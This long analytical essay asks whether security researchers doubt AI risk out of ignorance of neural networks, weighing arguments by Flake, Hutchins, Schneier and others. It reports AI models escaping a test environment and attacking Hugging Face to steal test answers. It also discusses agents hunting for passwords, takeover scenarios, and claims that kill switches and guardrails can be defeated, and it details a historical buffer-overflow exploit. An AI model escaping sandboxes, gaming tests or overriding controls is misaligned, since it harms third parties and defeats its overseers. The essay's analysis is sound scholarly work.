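# Do security researchers doubt AI risk because they misunderstand neural networks?

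## The dispute and how an explanation by ignorance can be tested

Information security, or infosec, is the work of finding, exploiting, fixing and studying weaknesses in computer systems. AI-risk research is a younger field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including by acting against its developers' intentions. Both groups study how complicated systems fail, but they often disagree about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many security practitioners doubt that LLMs lead to general intelligence, and doubt that general intelligence would cause the catastrophes AI-risk researchers expect.

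AI safety and security researchers are divided partly for historical reasons. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), AI safety research began with the long-term control of a possible artificial general intelligence (AGI), while cybersecurity research developed separately, and people still use "safety" and "security" inconsistently when discussing AI. Security professionals also disagree among themselves. In *I Have Two Groups of AI Friends*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2025) describes two camps among his colleagues, all of whom he considers smart and successful. One camp expects AI to transform society within years. The other considers it mostly a scam, comparable to the trade in NFTs, and often says that a model is "just next-token prediction".

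Some critics take that phrase as a sign of ignorance. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) does so in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column for the magazine The Argument. She was responding to Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic that LLMs produce text by making statistically informed guesses about which word comes next. Piper replied that this is false of ChatGPT and its competitors because it describes only one early stage of their training. She called it "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath coined for climate claims that are seldom literally false but always misleading. Piper was criticizing a journalist rather than a security researcher, but Harper's sentence is nearly the same as the one Miessler hears from his sceptical friends, so her diagnosis, if sound, should apply to them too. This is the knowledge-gap explanation,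 which holds that security people doubt AI risk because they lack a computer-science understanding of neural networks.

The reverse engineer Thomas Dullien, who publishes as Halvar Flake, makes the same accusation against people who worry about AI. He says he is baffled by intelligent people who credit matrix multiplication with almost magical human powers. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, Flake (2025) argues that people worried about AI misdescribe a mathematical function. Katja Grace and her colleagues (2017) raised a similar suspicion when they asked machine-learning researchers in a survey how far public concern about AI rests on misunderstandings of AI research. Since each side can accuse the other of not understanding the technology, the accusation alone proves little.

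### Usefulness, generality and danger

The word "sceptic" covers at least three doubts. A person may doubt that LLMs do valuable work, that they lead to general intelligence, or that they could cause a catastrophe, and can easily hold one of these doubts without the others. Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), an essay by a software developer well known in security, argues that LLMs already write much of the tedious code that programmers need, and that they would remain the second most important development of his career even if all progress stopped the day he wrote. He answers the objection that they will never amount to AGI by saying that he does not care. Flake thinks LLMs may matter as much as electrification did, even if nothing close to AGI ever arrives, yet he finds talk of a model "waking up" as odd as the same talk about a weather simulation. A person can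 also think AI is dangerous without expecting it to become generally intelligent. The Hacker News' *Why AI Does Not Need to Be Innovative* (2026), an article from the security industry, argues that LLMs are poor at the exceptional thinking that hacking requires but that AI can still be dangerous.

Doubt about AI risk also comes in degrees. In 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he did not think AI threatened human extinction at all and had read the sentence as a comparison of priorities. A count of signatures would therefore class him as alarmed, even though he is sceptical about extinction. Nicholas Carlini's *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) describes a range of harms, from students failing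 to learn because they rely on LLMs, up to outcomes that he thinks are exceptionally bad but likelier than doom.

A knowledge gap would affect some parts of this dispute more than others. What a network can learn bears directly on whether AI can become general, but the danger also depends on other things, some of them far from computer science. For example, the New Scientist essay *Facing AI extinction* (2023) argues that many people might accept a 1 per cent risk of losing control of an AI system if the other 99 per cent promised them enormous wealth and power. A reader who rejects that premise disagrees about human greed and prudence, and learning more about neural networks would not resolve that disagreement.

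The term "general intelligence" adds a further difficulty because people define it differently. One broad definition is the ability to learn and perform well across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An economic definition is the ability to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. A narrower but in one respect more demanding standard is the ability to do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

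A system might prove hard theorems and find flaws in software, but lose track of a small firm's accounts over the course of a month. It may come close to the research standard for AGI while failing the economic one. On the broad definition, the answer depends on which tasks count and whether the system gets better at the accounts with practice. Two people could therefore agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The choice of definition also matters for risk, because a system that outdoes the best scientists could arguably help to design its own successor even if it can't keep books. A sceptic who points to the bookkeeping has answered a question about employment, but not whether the system is dangerous.

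Miessler reports that his friend Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, denies that current models are real intelligence. Tests can provide evidence about this claim if "real" means reliable on new problems, but not if it means conscious, because the dispute is then not about performance. Piper asks why people who mean consciousness talk about token prediction instead of saying so.

### How a language model is built and run

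An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Flake pictures the resulting sequence of vectors as a path through a space of many dimensions. The network uses the path so far, up to a maximum length, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the random seed is fixed, the whole procedure is a mathematical function from one sequence to another.

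The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Developers set the weights first by pretraining. They feed the network a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, in bits, it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

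Suppose the text contains the words "overwrote the return address", and the network gave "return" a probability of 1/8 and "address" a probability of 1/2. Since 1/8 is 2⁻³, the word "return" costs 3 bits. The word "address" costs 1 bit. The average over the two is 2 bits, the same as if the network had hesitated each time between four equally likely tokens. Certainty about the right token costs nothing, whereas a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the loss, makes the changes and moves on to more text. (Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

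Two features of this formula matter to the dispute. First, the loss is the same whether a network reaches a good probability by recalling a phrase or by computing an answer. We need theory to determine how far a low loss forces a network to do anything like computing, and experiments to find out what trained networks actually do inside. Second, the loss is high when a rare token appears and the network had given it little chance, so always favoring common words is a bad strategy. The network does best with probabilities that fit the particular context.

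Pretraining alone does not produce a chatbot. Piper installed GPT-2, a small, old model that had only been pretrained, and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued her sentence with invented political history, because text like hers is not usually followed by an answer on the internet. Developers therefore follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses.

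The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own attempts, and human raters, a second model or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if a model writes eight versions of a program and two pass the tests, the update raises the probability of the token choices that led to those two and lowers it for the other six. The programs that pass need not appear in any human-written text.

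This step affects how well the phrase "stochastic parrot" fits current models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper to describe a system that strings words together by statistics, without reference to meaning. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges points out that the paper defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, and that the leading models have long since had other training on top. A commenter under Piper's column objected that this changes less than she thinks, because every LLM still emits next-token probabilities and later training merely shifts them. The commenter is right about the form of the output. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) took up the objection and argued that it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected human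 beings for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy is a good argument against inferring that a system merely predicts because it was trained to predict. It doesn't settle what happens inside a given model, since evolution also produced animals that cannot add.

Finally, an agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. In the version Ptacek describes, which programmers use, the model reads files, writes code, compiles it and runs the tests. If the model calls a function that does not exist, the compiler returns an error, the surrounding program feeds it back as new text, and the model tries again. The surrounding program is simple conventional software that Ptacek reckons a competent developer could write in a weekend. Someone who has only pasted answers from a chat window into an editor has not seen this loop at work, and may misjudge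 LLMs for that reason even if they understand the loss function perfectly well.

### What an explanation of doubt can establish

Proof that sceptics doubt AI risk out of ignorance would remove a reason to trust their judgement, but it would not change the size of the risk. Similarly, if a security analyst believes there is an intruder in her company's network only because she misread a log file, finding the mistake removes her reason for the belief, but there could still be an intruder.

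Someone's opinion is evidence to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If a well-informed sceptic is twice as likely to express doubt in a world where no catastrophe is coming as in one where it is, hearing that doubt should move the observer's odds to 1 to 8. If the sceptic knows nothing relevant and would express doubt in either world, the odds should stay at 1 to 4 rather than rise. Ignorance can reduce the weight of a sceptic's opinion to zero, but an argument the sceptic has written down can still be sound when judged on its premises.

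The same applies to AI-risk researchers. Flake suspects that many leading figures in AI chose their careers because they already believed AGI was within reach. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *AI Risks* (2023), treat the public dispute over AI as partly a contest over power and resources. Even if both observations are accurate, the warnings could still be correct. Why security people doubt AI risk is therefore a separate question from whether they are right, and evidence on one often doesn't bear on the other.

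### Four tests

**Do the sceptics' arguments contain errors about networks?** Answering this means finding the technical premise in an argument, checking it, and seeing whether the conclusion still holds once the premise is corrected. For example, an article in The Hacker News argues that training optimises LLMs to predict the most likely outcome, whereas hacking is the search for the anomaly. This premise confuses what is common in general with what is likely in context. After three pages of analysis that narrow down a bug, the one strange input that triggers it may be the most probable continuation, and reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for finding such inputs. Correcting this error does not establish that LLMs are good at finding anomalies, which only trials on real software can show.

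Vague slogans have to be split into specific claims before anyone can check them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* does this for the claim that LLMs are stochastic parrots. In one version of the claim, an LLM is only a high-order Markov chain, a system of statistical transitions between symbols taken from its training data. If that means a table of counted transitions, the claim is false, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts, and no body of text could fill more than a tiny fraction of such a table. The network must therefore generalise somehow, though this calculation doesn't show how well.

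Other disagreements persist even when both sides fully agree about the mechanism. Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, accepts Flake's account of LLMs as functions on sequences but rejects his conclusion that human terms should not be applied to them. Neither man's position depends on misunderstanding the computer science. Beyond the basics, there are also no agreed answers against which to test someone's understanding. The blogger kripken (2026) contrasts scientists who write that nobody understands how language models work with a preprint by Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel, who regard such talk as mysticism about a known mechanism. Misdescribing the training procedure would be fair evidence that a sceptic misunderstands neural networks, but taking one side of that dispute hardly would.

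**Do people who know more about networks doubt less?** If ignorance produces the doubt, security people who have trained models themselves should be less sceptical than colleagues who have not. Surveys can look for this pattern, but two things complicate the results. First, people who expect much of AI are more likely to study it, a form of the self-selection Flake describes, so their belief may have come before their knowledge. Second, several kinds of knowledge are relevant. *Facing AI extinction* says that AI researchers, who presumably know how networks learn, are often ignorant of the arguments for existential risk. A survey that measured only general familiarity with AI would not separate these two kinds of knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, warn of catastrophe, but two people are too small a sample to represent a profession.

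Piper's own experience gives some reason to doubt that learning the computer science is what changes minds. In her experience, how seriously people take AI depends most on whether their daily work has led them to use it. A programmer who watches an agent repair a crashing program learns what the system can do but nothing about gradient descent. Using AI, rather than studying computer science, would close that gap in experience.

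Security researchers' doubt could have causes other than ignorance. Miessler attributes the split among his friends to their outlook on life, especially their attitude to change. Harriet Farlow, who founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to raise awareness of AI security, recalls in UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* that she was asking businesses to care about something they had never heard of, when the only evidence was classified. The essay *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* describes hackers' custom of giving no credit for a claimed flaw until somebody produces a proof of concept, i.e., a working demonstration. Someone who applies that rule to AI risk may understand neural networks thoroughly and still be waiting for a demonstration. The histories of people who changed their minds can help distinguish these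 explanations if they record what came first. A change of mind that follows a machine learning course, before any striking demonstration, favours the knowledge-gap explanation, while one that follows a demonstration, with no study in between, counts against it.

**Did the sceptics' predictions fail where people who understood networks better predicted correctly?** A commenter in the discussion of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed in their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That prediction failed, but Bender and Koller were computational linguists, so the failure is weak support for the idea that doubt comes from lack of training. A proper comparison needs a control group of people who understood networks better and who answered the same question at the same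 time, before the result was known. If the control group was right and the security sceptics were wrong, understanding made the difference. If both groups were equally surprised, we learn that the behaviour of LLMs was hard to foresee, but very little about who had studied them.

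## The arguments security practitioners give

Ignorance of neural networks is a poor explanation for the views of Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake. He is a mathematician and computer scientist, and his website lists a series of his experiments on neural networks. His argument about LLMs also starts with an accurate account of what they compute, so any mistake must come later in the argument.

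### A model as a function

In his 2025 essay, Flake argues that because an LLM is a function on sequences, people should stop describing it in human terms. He reasons that words such as "values", "ethics" and "goals" apply to human beings, not to functions.

A neural network is a function between long lists of numbers, but that doesn't show that it can't have goals. Flake reports that someone answered a blunter version of the argument by saying that a brain is just some proteins and currents. This reply can be extended, because physics describes a brain by rules that take its present state and inputs to its next state, and such a rule is also a function between long lists of numbers. If being a function ruled out having goals, people couldn't have goals either.

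Flake answers that people differ dramatically from LLMs. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped people, hormones and energy levels affect their thinking, and nobody can calculate the probability that a given person will say a given sentence, whereas for an LLM the calculation is trivial. The last difference concerns what observers know, and a person wouldn't lose her goals if neuroscientists learned to calculate the probability of her next sentence. The other differences are real, but we can't infer from them which abilities an LLM lacks. A chess program, for example, is a function from positions to moves, and it will beat a human opponent whether or not that person says it wants to win.

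Flake's comparison of an LLM with a weather simulation also fails in an important way, because a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, while a program written by an LLM is a real program that a computer can run. Flake recognizes this. He finds it unsurprising that an agent might become an "insider threat", because anything can happen when a random sequence generator has access to a shell, the program users type commands into. He objects only to talking about the generator as if it were conspiring. His argument therefore supports none of the three doubts directly. He says that LLMs have largely solved language processing as the field stood a few years ago, and he expects them to keep improving steeply for a while. He leaves open whether they will become general.

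His account of training barely mentions reinforcement learning. He describes training as imitation of human text, plus some automatically generated and checked text, followed by nudges away from undesirable output. A model trained with reinforcement learning is still a function, but including this step would weaken his contrast between LLMs and creatures shaped by selection, because reinforcement learning also selects for results.

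In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander supports his analogy with evolution by arguing that the slogan "just a next-token predictor" may describe people as well as it describes LLMs. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because adding helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child doing a sum isn't guessing the teacher's words.

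Alexander also describes research at Anthropic into how a Claude model determines where to break a line of text. The network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, and the network does it with a kind of geometry. Counting characters is far from planning an attack, but the example shows that saying a model "predicts tokens" doesn't explain how it predicts them.

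### What the word "goal" would have to mean

Flake proposes replacing the human vocabulary with a mathematical problem. On his account, making an LLM safe means putting a limit on the probability that it generates undesirable sequences. For a prompt *c* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the output is

p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

and the risk for that prompt is the sum of these probabilities over every undesirable output. Any single term is easy to compute, but the sum is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ outputs of 100 tokens, and developers can describe the undesirable ones only by giving examples.

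Sampling provides limited assurance. If 10,000 trial runs produce no undesirable outputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce 300 undesirable outputs daily. Attackers increase the risk because they choose the prompt. Flake, approaching alignment as a security researcher, points out that for every undesirable output short enough to fit in the model's context, some prompt maximises its probability.

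In this proposal, "undesirable" is hard to define. The same tokens, such as a command that deletes a database, may be correct on a test machine and disastrous on a live one. A list of forbidden sequences can't capture that difference, so an adequate description has to include the effects of the output, and it is hard to do that without a word like "goal".

Pursuing an outcome can be defined without reference to minds. We might say that a system pursues an outcome if, when something blocks its route, it tends to reach the outcome by another route, and does so for many different obstacles. A falling rock fails this test, as does an agent that stops when a server refuses it permission. An agent that looks for somebody else's password passes. Researchers can count how often each response occurs without deciding whether the system is conscious.

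Goedecke defends human terms on similar grounds. He argues that training after pretraining narrows a model from every kind of writer to one fairly consistent character, so calling OpenAI's model 4o more obsequious than its model o3 is a succinct way to describe a real difference in behaviour. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe a "genie coefficient", which measures how far an agent's actions drift from what a person really meant. Somebody still has to judge what the person meant, but people routinely make such judgements.

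Refusing to describe models in psychological terms can also make their behaviour harder to predict. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) discussed two OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. A reader objected that the models had not thought anything, and that some weights had merely "cascaded" towards behaviour the training allowed. That is true of everything a network does, so it can't help anyone predict which models will break into companies.

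Flake's complaint still applies to people who use such words loosely. Anyone who says that a model has values or wants to survive should be able to say what observation would show otherwise, and "it might wake up" has no such test. But this is a reason to make clearer claims about danger, and those claims may turn out to be true.

### Pattern matching and the path to general intelligence

Marcus Hutchins, who blogs as MalwareTech, argues in his essay *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025) that LLMs "are not, and never will be AGI". He defines AGI as a model that surpasses humans in the ability to learn, reason, think and adapt. His conclusion follows from his two premises: LLMs match statistical patterns and do not reason, and nothing that cannot reason can be AGI.

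He supports the premise about reasoning with two studies by Apple, his own experiments and an appeal to simplicity. He says that because humans wrote the training data, the output would look like human reasoning whether or not any reasoning took place, just as a photocopier can reproduce his article without thinking. He argues that simpler processes explain everything LLMs do, so we should not assume that they also reason.

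Hutchins's main example is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. A traveller has to ferry all three across a river in a boat that holds one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. He reports that early models solved it but produced nonsense when a lion replaced the wolf. Later models handled the lion but failed on altered versions, such as one in which the boat could carry everything at once. Developers fixed those failures too, and Hutchins strongly suspects they did so by building sub-models for specific problems.

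He gives no evidence for the sub-models, and his reasoning leaves the LLM no way to pass, because he takes a failure to show that it cannot reason and a success to show that somebody patched it. A fairer test would draw puzzles at random. Six items form 15 pairs, each either safe or unsafe to leave together, and the boat may hold one to six items, which makes 196,608 puzzles. An ordinary program can solve each one, or show that it has no solution, by searching at most 128 arrangements of traveller and items. Developers could patch a few famous variants by hand, but a model that reliably solved random ones would need a general method.

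A deeper difficulty is that pattern matching can also be reasoning. "Never leave two incompatible things alone together" is a pattern, and a schoolchild who applies it to a lion and a lettuce is reasoning. Hutchins needs to say which kinds of pattern matching don't count as reasoning.

The failures of the models he tried do not show what later training can produce, so he also needs an argument for "never". He argues that LLMs no longer improve much with more data and size, and that they will run short of human writing as publishers put their work behind paywalls and machine-written text fills the web. He dismisses chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, as patching the flaws of LLMs with more LLMs.

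A knowledge gap matters here, because Hutchins treats human text as almost the only thing an LLM can learn from and leaves out reinforcement learning, which can reward chains of steps that no human ever wrote. Once reinforcement learning is included, the argument for a ceiling is much weaker for tasks whose results a machine can verify. It still has some force for work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

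Hutchins's best argument doesn't depend on how networks learn. He says that if a machine with access to all recorded knowledge could think, it would be making groundbreaking discoveries, and in August 2025 he asked where they were. He calls producing truly novel work the true measure of an LLM's intelligence and reasoning, though he also wrote that he was always open to being proven wrong. A year later, Schneier (2026) and Kasra Rafi argued that AI did not yet mean the end of mathematics, but granted that AIs were producing "stunning mathematical results at the level of PhD researchers". By Hutchins's measure, then, LLMs can reason, at least in mathematics.

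Flake's *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024) contains a related argument about scientific revolutions, which the historian Thomas Kuhn described as changes in the basic framework of a science. Flake reasons that an LLM learns to imitate the language of its training text, but a revolution changes the language scientists use, so it is unclear how predicting tokens could produce one. As evidence, he says that the models of the time could not write text consisting of word pairs that were rare or absent in their training data.

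The test seems to measure the wrong thing, because a revolutionary sentence can consist entirely of familiar word pairs. "The earth moves around the sun" contains only one adjacent pair that "the sun moves around the earth" does not. That pair is "earth moves", which could have appeared in any old book on earthquakes. Flake's premise about imitation also describes only pretraining, so his argument has the same gap as Hutchins's. But he put it more cautiously, writing that he was not yet convinced that models could take in new knowledge from their context.

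Hutchins uses LLMs regularly and considers them neither useless nor revolutionary. When he gave one several thousand dollars and a brokerage account, it often failed to look up current share prices and traded on figures more than a year old. He says little about danger, except that talk of a word processor killing everyone is bluster for investors. He explains the industry's spending as a hedge, because a large company could lose almost everything if a rival had AGI and it didn't, so the investment makes sense even if AGI is unlikely. This explanation may well be right, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible or harmless.

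### Coins, factories and killer whales

The rest of Flake's 2024 essay is about the dangers of AI, particularly a "fast takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves itself and overwhelms humanity. He was responding to a 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. In Flake's summary of the scenario, people build an AGI and have it improve itself. It gains an immense technological advantage, comes into conflict with humanity, and persuades some humans to help it build a lethal self-replicating organism.

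Flake replies that nobody can reason their way to new technology without experiments, because written knowledge is incomplete and often wrong. Probability textbooks are full of biased coins, but when he and another mathematician spent a drunken evening trying to make one with pliers, they found it very hard to achieve even a reliable bias of 52 to 48. He also considers it safe to assume that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document on the major chipmakers' computers. China still cannot make the most advanced chips, because the documents leave out details of the process. Even the cleverest manufacturer needs five to eight weeks or longer to make a single wafer of chips.

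These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could invent and build a weapon in an afternoon. They hardly depend on any view of neural networks, so a better account of training would not remove them. They are weaker reasons to doubt a slower catastrophe, in which an AI has years to run experiments or gets people to run them. Software is also an exception, which matters to security researchers. Flake himself says that theory stays close to practice in software most of the time, and a hacker can test an attack on a program in seconds and try again without waiting for a factory.

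One of his claims in this part does concern neural networks. He writes that a model trained on text will never understand why biased coins are hard to make, because an AI cannot distinguish a thought experiment from a real one. The conclusion is doubtful, since he explains the difficulty himself and the next model can learn it from his essay. The reason he gives is false for agents, which run programs and receive the actual results. His argument is stronger for skills that nobody has written down, such as a woodworker's.

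His best-known thought experiment is about killer whales. He says that if size were all that intelligence needed, an orca would already be more intelligent than any human, so he asks us to imagine one with all of humanity's written knowledge and a keyboard for sending email. He then asks how quickly it could devise and carry out a plot to kill us all. He means to show that intelligence achieves little without hands and fire. But much of the argument's appeal comes from our knowing that real orcas can't read, which we are supposed to set aside. The orca could also get the people it emails to act for it, as human leaders have long done with their followers.

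Flake also objects that these scenarios give the AI a series of almost risk-free moves, although every move in a real conflict can go wrong and gives the opponent an opening. If a plan needs ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰). We should therefore expect to see failed attempts, which counts against the idea that humanity would get no warning. But a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be intolerable, and some failed attempts would leave the attacker free to try again.

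### Dangerous knowledge

A different argument comes from the long dispute in security over whether to publish attack methods. In a short blog post, *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, the security engineer Alec Muffett comments on a report of the same name from a research centre at Georgetown University. The report discusses tests for dangerous capabilities in AI, including knowledge of how to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Muffett thanks the AI community for taking so many "professional fearmongers" away from information security. He rejects three assumptions he finds in the report: that some knowledge is too dangerous for the internet, that the problem in cybersecurity is the attack tool and not the vulnerability, and that people are not already at risk of being deceived.

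His argument supports doubt only about danger, and it makes no claim about neural networks that could be mistaken. Its weakness is that it applies the customs of software to other fields. Publishing an attack on a web browser can make everyone safer because the developer can issue a fix within days, but nobody can issue a fix for the human immune system.

Flake's point about unwritten skill would support Muffett's argument, because a recipe is less dangerous if following it takes an apprenticeship. But someone whose attempt fails can describe the failure to a chatbot and ask what to do next, which they can't do with a document. Schneier wrote in June 2026 that AI systems are in effect universal advisers for people who want to do harm.

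Muffett expects the objection that AI increases the scale of familiar harms, and replies that security people made the same argument about spam and lost. Regardless, the economics of deception support the objection. Suppose one fraudulent message in a thousand succeeds and brings in $1,000, so the average message earns $1. A criminal who spends $10 of labour researching and personalising each message loses money. If a model can write equally good messages for a cent each, the criminal earns a hundred times what they spend, even with the same success rate.

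### Harm without malice

Schneier's 2023 reasons for not expecting extinction were also unrelated to token prediction. He agreed with three other writers that runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects a series of less intelligent and less hostile machines to arrive long before any malevolent one. Schneier concluded that we would see new security risks coming well in advance. He still thought catastrophic risk deserved attention, because AI and robots act on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw compromises every system of the same kind.

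By 2026 Schneier was describing a danger much closer to the one that AI-risk researchers study. In the essay on the OpenAI incident, he compares AI agents to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not want. He also cites King Midas and the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment popular among AI-risk researchers in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them. He argues that human language always leaves goals underspecified, so forbidding one loophole leaves others. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Schneier (2026) says that hacking by AIs on their own, without malice, is potentially the most destabilising kind of AI hacking, and that the trend needs no major breakthrough. He does not expect people to catch every error, and told Bouček (2026), in the interview *Bruce Schneier*, that AI makes many decisions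 too fast, or on too large a scale, for a human to review.

Schneier still doubts AGI. In August 2026 he and Nathan Sanders called the aim of supplanting humans with it "fanciful and anti-social", though that same month they described AI as legitimately useful for a wide range of tasks. He can doubt AGI and still take the danger of AI seriously, because an agent can misread an instruction without being generally intelligent. Raghavan and Schneier add that people don't need to know how AI works to have a say in how society uses it, any more than they need to understand a diesel engine to want clean air.

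Other practitioners blamed the same incident on bad engineering. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", while Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a massive control failure. They may be right about OpenAI, but a weak sandbox explains only how the models could get out, not why they went on to attack another company. Security analysts normally treat the first as a question about the vulnerability and the second as a separate question about the threat.

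Schneier himself responded by calling nearly every proposed control futile, including pauses, export controls and kill switches. He argues partly that an openly released model cannot have guardrails. This is a mistake about neural networks, because training can build refusals into the weights a developer releases. Nine days after he reposted the essay, his blog carried a report of a defence that stops AI agents from attacking by showing them forbidden topics. It worked on models from Chinese developers, whose best-known models are open. But correcting the mistake doesn't show that the controls would work, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

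If Schneier is right about the controls, his 2023 argument is much weaker. The warning from Brooks's unpleasant machines was reassuring only if people could use it to do something about the worse ones. Schneier now thinks the early machines have arrived and nobody can stop their successors. He may still have good reasons not to expect extinction, but advance warning can no longer be one of them.

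## Standards of proof, and the people who changed their minds

Security practitioners base most of their arguments on experience of breaking and defending systems, and few of those arguments depend on a claim about what neural networks can learn. This suggests an alternative to the knowledge-gap explanation, which is that security people may understand the technology well enough but ask for better evidence than AI-risk researchers usually offer. Hackers sum up their standard as "POC || GTFO", a rude way of saying "show a proof of concept or leave".

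### Proof of concept, or leave

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends this custom to AI-risk researchers. Its author, who goes by lc, published it on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers write. lc imagines a 1980s conversation with the developer of fingerd, a program that reported who was using a networked computer. The developer has written it in C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a message.

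In one version of the story, a partygoer who has heard about this weakness warns the developer, who asks what an attack would look like. The partygoer guesses that an attacker would send an overlong message and overwrite the program's own instructions. The developer makes the instructions read-only, and both go away satisfied. But the attack that eventually arrives doesn't touch the instructions, and most of the internet goes down. (The real fingerd had such a flaw, and the Morris worm spread through it in 1988.)

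In the other version, the developer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, finds that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with something worse. A sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password. The computer stores a 4-byte address 800 bytes past the end of that space and continues from that address when the current function finishes. A message of 64 + 800 + 4 = 868 bytes overwrites the address. The partygoer makes the new address point back into the message, which contains a long run of "do nothing" instructions followed by 385 bytes of code that give the attacker a command line. Because the run is long, the address only has to be roughly right.

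The developer can now see a relevant defence, which is to stop the computer from executing anything in that region of memory. lc admits that this wouldn't have saved the internet either, because an attacker can combine pieces of the program's existing code instead. But the two characters now understand the problem correctly, so they can try to work out the attacker's next move.

lc thinks security needs this rule because the field rewards alarm. Nobody notices the company that ransomware didn't hit, so a researcher who lists every possible disaster gets credit for the few that happen, and people forget the others. Researchers earn more when threats look serious, and the profession attracts people who already believe that security is a big social problem. Novices also find it very easy to invent an attack that looks as though it ought to work, because they don't know what the defenders have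 already thought of. lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning threats that aren't on the board.

One of lc's examples of an overrated threat is Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This is an awkward example because in 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien (Halvar Flake) published a working Rowhammer attack that gave an ordinary program control of a Linux computer. lc may still be right that such attacks seldom succeed against well-run systems, since a proof of concept shows that an attack is possible but not how often anyone will manage to use it.

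If lc is right about the custom, security people who are unmoved by a story about AI and extinction are treating it the way they treat their own colleagues' stories. They can do this without having any view about neural networks.

### Where the rule runs out

Nobody can give a full proof of concept for human extinction, because nobody would survive it, so lc accepts smaller demonstrations and ranks them in the discussion below the post. The best would be a real product acting against its own developer's intentions. The second best is a failure that a researcher reproduces with standard machine-learning tools, and the third is a failure that appears only under deliberately strange training conditions. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face came close to the top of this ranking, although they were taking a test rather than serving customers.

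One commenter objected that perhaps fewer than 10,000 people, nearly all of them at AI companies, had access to models capable enough for a useful demonstration. lc replied that researchers could at least try with public models, and that a sceptic who asked to see sample code first would not be unreasonable. Another commenter thought researchers already had proofs of concept in which models learned the wrong goal, but considered them weak because they lacked important features of the deception that AI-risk researchers fear.

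Security people also make exceptions to the rule. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, presumes that somebody could exploit certain crashes with enough effort. It treats them as security flaws without waiting for an exploit, because attackers have turned many similar crashes into break-ins. In 2006, cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a quantum computer that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. They took the threat seriously because they had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers that protect internet traffic.

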